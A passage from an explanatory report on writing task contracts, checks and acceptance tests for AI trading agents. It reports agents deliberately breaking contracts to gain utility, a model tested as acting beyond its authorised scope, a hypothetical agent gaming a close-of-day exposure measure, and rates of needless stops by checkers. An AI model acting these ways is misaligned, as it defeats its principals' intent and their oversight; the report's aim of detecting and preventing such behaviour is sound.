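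The prototype gave the expected decision in all 616 test cases, but Tang and colleagues wrote the cases, the rules and the expected answers themselves. The result shows that the code follows its specification, not that it makes trading safer. Of 90 cases that passed when the system issued the receipt, it rejected 61 on a second check at the moment of use. A digital-asset platform has used the part that checks replies to customers, and an internal review was strongly positive, but the researchers give no figures from it.

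The prototype doesn't yet stop an agent from using the same receipt twice for the same order. An agent with approval to short 20 futures could send the order again and hedge the whole portfolio. The amount check in the earlier table would catch this because it counts existing and pending positions.

### Tracing an order back to the request

A limit check can't tell whether a permitted number came from the principal or from the model. She and colleagues built ProvenanceGuard, which they published in July 2026, to trace it. Before an action that would change something, a language model checks three things in turn:

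1. The tool has to suit the step the agent is working on.
2. Values that should come from the context have to follow from the request or an earlier result. An agent may enter 1,700 dollars for two months' rent, for example, if the user gave a monthly rent of 850.
3. The context must not support a different action equally well. The checking model doesn't see the proposed action at this stage, so it can't simply find reasons to approve it.

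If any check fails, the system blocks the action and can ask the user. An order for 20 futures would fail under "hedge if needed" because nothing in the request leads to 20. Under the rewritten contract, the number can be derived by taking half of 10 million dollars and dividing it by 250,000.

She and her colleagues compared this method with simply asking a model whether an action matched the user's intent. The table gives average percentages across 11 models.

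| Result | Simple question | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a wrong action, mostly after vague requests (148 runs) | 44.3 | 2.1 |
| Missed a wrong action in office tasks (62 runs) | 32.4 | 18.7 |
| Stopped an action that matched the request (34 runs) | 10.9 | 14.5 |
| Stopped an office task that was going correctly (326 runs) | 31.2 | 13.0 |

The gain on vague requests is large, but the rate of needless stops is much less certain because only 34 runs tested it directly. ProvenanceGuard relies on the agent's own plan and doesn't check free-form text, so it would miss a misleading e-mail sent to the right person. It cost about one cent per case on four commercial models. Each check took 2.9 seconds on the fastest reported setup and 7.5 seconds on a local one, which is acceptable for a daily hedge.

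The third check may be stricter than a principal wants. The hedge contract permits 18 to 22 futures, so an order for 20 has four permitted alternatives. Unless the harness treated all five sizes as equivalent, it would interrupt an agent that is complying with the contract.

### When breaking an agreement pays

An agent can also understand a clause and break it anyway. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, August 2026) tested this with a simulated supply contract in which a customer and a supplier alternate payments and deliveries over 11 weeks. The researchers gave 180 prepared contracts to Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, and told the models to maximise their own utility, a score for how well each side did.

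Against partners that honoured the contract, the agents broke it first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol did so most often as a customer, typically by withholding the last payment after all the goods had arrived. It averaged a utility of 366, compared with 344 for a program that honoured the contract. Breaches remained common even when the contract's terms could be met 95% of the time, so difficulty doesn't explain them. In a preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning, about 94% of customers' breaches and 56% of suppliers' appeared deliberate.

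The agents' instructions named a goal but didn't mention a duty to keep promises. As in AM-Bench, the agents acted as if an unstated limit didn't exist. When Sajja and colleagues prohibited breaches or told the agents that the parties would deal with each other again, the breach rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%, often with a significant loss of utility. A principal whose agent makes deals should therefore include a duty to keep promises in the contract and, where possible, put the payment in escrow so that the agent can't withhold it.

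The researchers also prompted agents to negotiate clauses for unexpected events, such as a failed delivery. The agents added more of these clauses, but this barely changed how completely the contract specified the parties' actions or how likely the parties were to be able to fulfil the contract.

These agents broke agreements with another party, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent disobeys its own principal. OpenAI's tests are closer to that question. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra's planned October release after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become less likely to leave tasks unfinished, and OpenAI's head of safety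 systems said it was hard to balance persistence against staying in scope. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes simulations that the UK's AI Security Institute ran without OpenAI's standard safeguards, in which GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked targets outside an explicitly stated scope.

### Whether contracts narrow the spread

A direct test would give agents the same financial task with and without a full task contract and compare their final positions. Neither Barton and colleagues nor the researchers who proposed the contract schemes ran such a test. The available evidence addresses only parts of the claim.

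| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Settling one open choice narrows the results | Gao and Xiao's agents agreed closely on trading volume once grouped by the measure they had used | Indirect, because the agents chose the measure themselves |
| Clear tasks lead to more consistent tool calls | Yagubyan found more similar arguments on clear tasks than on vague ones | Indirect, because the tasks differed in other ways |
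| Agents follow stated preferences | The newest models in the shopping experiments almost never broke a stated budget, colour or brand | Direct for simple purchases |
| Structured settings steer trading | Trading frequency followed the activity slider in the live onchain market | Direct for average behaviour, with no measure of spread at each setting |
| Stating the intended reading brings agents closer to it | Five models in FinInteract gave the intended answer over 90% of the time once they had the hidden note | Direct for questions about company filings |
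| A full contract narrows the spread of real positions | None | Absent |

One attempt to remove ambiguities from an agent's instructions helped mainly on the questions used to develop it. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (Galeone, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied a research agent that comes with a public benchmark of financial questions. An automated tool used the agent's failures on 18 questions to add advice to its instructions, including five rules for recurring ambiguities such as gross and net interest. The share of grading criteria that the agent met rose by 14 percentage points on those questions. On nine questions that the tool had not been given, it rose by 1.5 points (95% confidence interval −5.3 to +7.2), though nine questions are too few to exclude a modest benefit.

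### The acceptance test

The owner therefore has to test the contract with the agent that will use it. The test reuses the frozen situations and the spread measures from the earlier runs and adds a written answer for each situation.

1. Before any run, write down which actions would be correct in each situation and what result counts as a pass. Work from the objective, without copying the contract's numbers.
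2. Rerun the old situations with the contract in place of the original instruction. Keep the model, the harness and the number of runs the same.
3. Reword the contract without changing its meaning, and move some clauses. The correct actions should stay the same.
4. Add cases on both sides of every boundary.
5. Run some situations that nobody looked at while writing the contract.
6. Record the orders that the harness blocked as well as the final positions. Otherwise a contract that the model keeps misreading can look successful.

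The next table gives boundary cases for the hedge contract. The portfolio is worth 10 million dollars unless the case changes its value.

| Situation | Correct action |
|---|---|
| The portfolio closes exactly 5% below its high | Do nothing |
| It closes 5.1% below its high, with no hedge in place | Short 18 to 22 futures |
| It is still 5.1% below its high, with 20 futures already short | Place no new order |
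| It is 6% lower only because the owner withdrew money | Do nothing |
| The hedge would need 600,001 dollars of margin | Ask |
| Prices are still stale after one reload, and the owner hasn't replied an hour before the close | Place no order and tell the owner |

The owner should report spread and agreement with the written answers separately, since identical runs can all be wrong.

In the invented case, three of ten runs of "hedge if needed" chose the futures that the owner wanted. Suppose nine of ten do so with the contract. If the contract made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur only about 2% of the time. An improvement from five to seven would be much weaker evidence, since a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 65% of the time. An agent can also have a good average but still often fail at least one case. If it handles each of the six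 boundary cases correctly 95% of the time, it gets all six right in only about 74% of complete passes.

A single forbidden action, such as borrowing or trading the wrong instrument, should fail the test regardless of the average. The owner can then decide whether to rewrite the clause or have the harness enforce it.

### How a contract fails

An agent can follow the contract's wording and still defeat its purpose. The hedge contract measures exposure at the close, so an agent could short 20 futures just before the close and buy them back the next morning. Every recorded exposure would be 0.50, but the owner would have no protection during the trading day. The signs are trades clustered around the measurement time and losses that don't shrink even though the record looks perfect. Measuring exposure at unannounced times would reveal the problem, and the contract should then require the hedge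 to stay in place.

A precise limit can be wrong. If the owner types 0.05 instead of 0.50, the harness enforces the mistaken figure and the agent hedges about 95% of the portfolio every time. The spread across runs is close to zero, but none of them match the owner's written answer. That answer has to come from the objective, because one based on the mistyped limit would match the runs and hide the error.

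When clauses conflict, runs usually split into groups, with the agent citing a different clause in each. Barton and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a permanent holding but sets the slider for a short holding period. The harness can flag this conflict before the agent trades. The contract should also state early which clause takes priority. When the onchain team placed high-priority exceptions after the general pacing guidance, the guidance still blocked action in 68.6% of observations. The team fixed this by putting the exceptions first.

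An outdated contract may stop working. Suppose the owner withdraws most of the portfolio and leaves 1.2 million dollars. Shorting two futures of 250,000 dollars each gives an exposure of 0.58, and shorting three gives 0.38. No whole number of futures meets the target, so the agent can only ask or break a rule. An increase in blocked orders, or in questions about a field that used to be clear, is a sign that circumstances have changed. The owner should set a date to review the contract, and should review it sooner after any large withdrawal or change of broker.

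Constant escalation can have an equally simple cause. Suppose the broker raises the margin for each future from 25,000 to 35,000 dollars. Even the smallest permitted hedge, 18 futures, now needs 630,000 dollars, which is over the agent's limit, so every hedge goes to the owner for approval. The owner will see more questions per trade and may start approving them within seconds. Raising the limit would fix this problem, while telling the agent to ask less often could also suppress questions the owner needs to see.

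### Monitoring after release

Once the agent is in use, the owner has to distinguish a real change from ordinary variation. Galeone and colleagues ran their financial research agent seven times on the same 18 questions without changing anything. In each run, it met between 105 and 123 of 149 grading criteria. Between consecutive runs, 15 to 28 criteria switched between pass and fail, and the total cost changed by up to 17%. The researchers call this variation "drift", although they compared identical runs and did not follow the agent over months of use.

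One optimisation tool accepted a new instruction because the agent met seven more criteria, even though two runs of the unchanged agent had also differed by seven. An owner can avoid this mistake by running the accepted contract several times on a fixed set of situations and recording the normal range of results. The owner should repeat these runs regularly, such as every month, and after any change to the model, harness, tools or contract. A result outside the normal range calls for an investigation, as does even a single forbidden action.

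Comparing final positions is better than comparing every step that led to them. Galeone and colleagues cite DFAH-Bench, a test that replays financial decisions. Repeated decisions agreed 94% to 95% of the time, but the exact sequences of tool calls agreed only 67% to 69% of the time. An alarm based on tool sequences would often go off even when the decision was the same.

Galeone and colleagues sorted 20 failed runs by who would make the repair, assigning 13 to the agent's instructions, three to its tools, four to the model and none to the data. These numbers depend on how the researchers defined responsibility. For instance, when the agent read an outdated company filing, they counted it as a problem with the instructions, because the remedy was to tell the agent to check the period. When four other models classified the same runs, their accounts of what had gone wrong mostly agreed, but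 66 of their 80 judgements placed the fault with the model. An owner and a provider should agree on such definitions before a loss, or they may agree on the facts and still argue about who has to act.

The same study shows how to use the normal range when deciding whether to accept a change. A set of changes, mainly a cheaper model for reading documents, cut the cost on unseen questions to 34% of the original (95% confidence interval 22% to 58%), a much larger difference than the variation between identical runs. The tool also tested an instruction telling the agent to combine its questions about each document. The instruction saved almost nothing when placed in a tool's description and 16% when placed in the main instructions. But the costs of two identical runs had differed by 17%, so the 16% saving doesn't show that moving the instruction helped.
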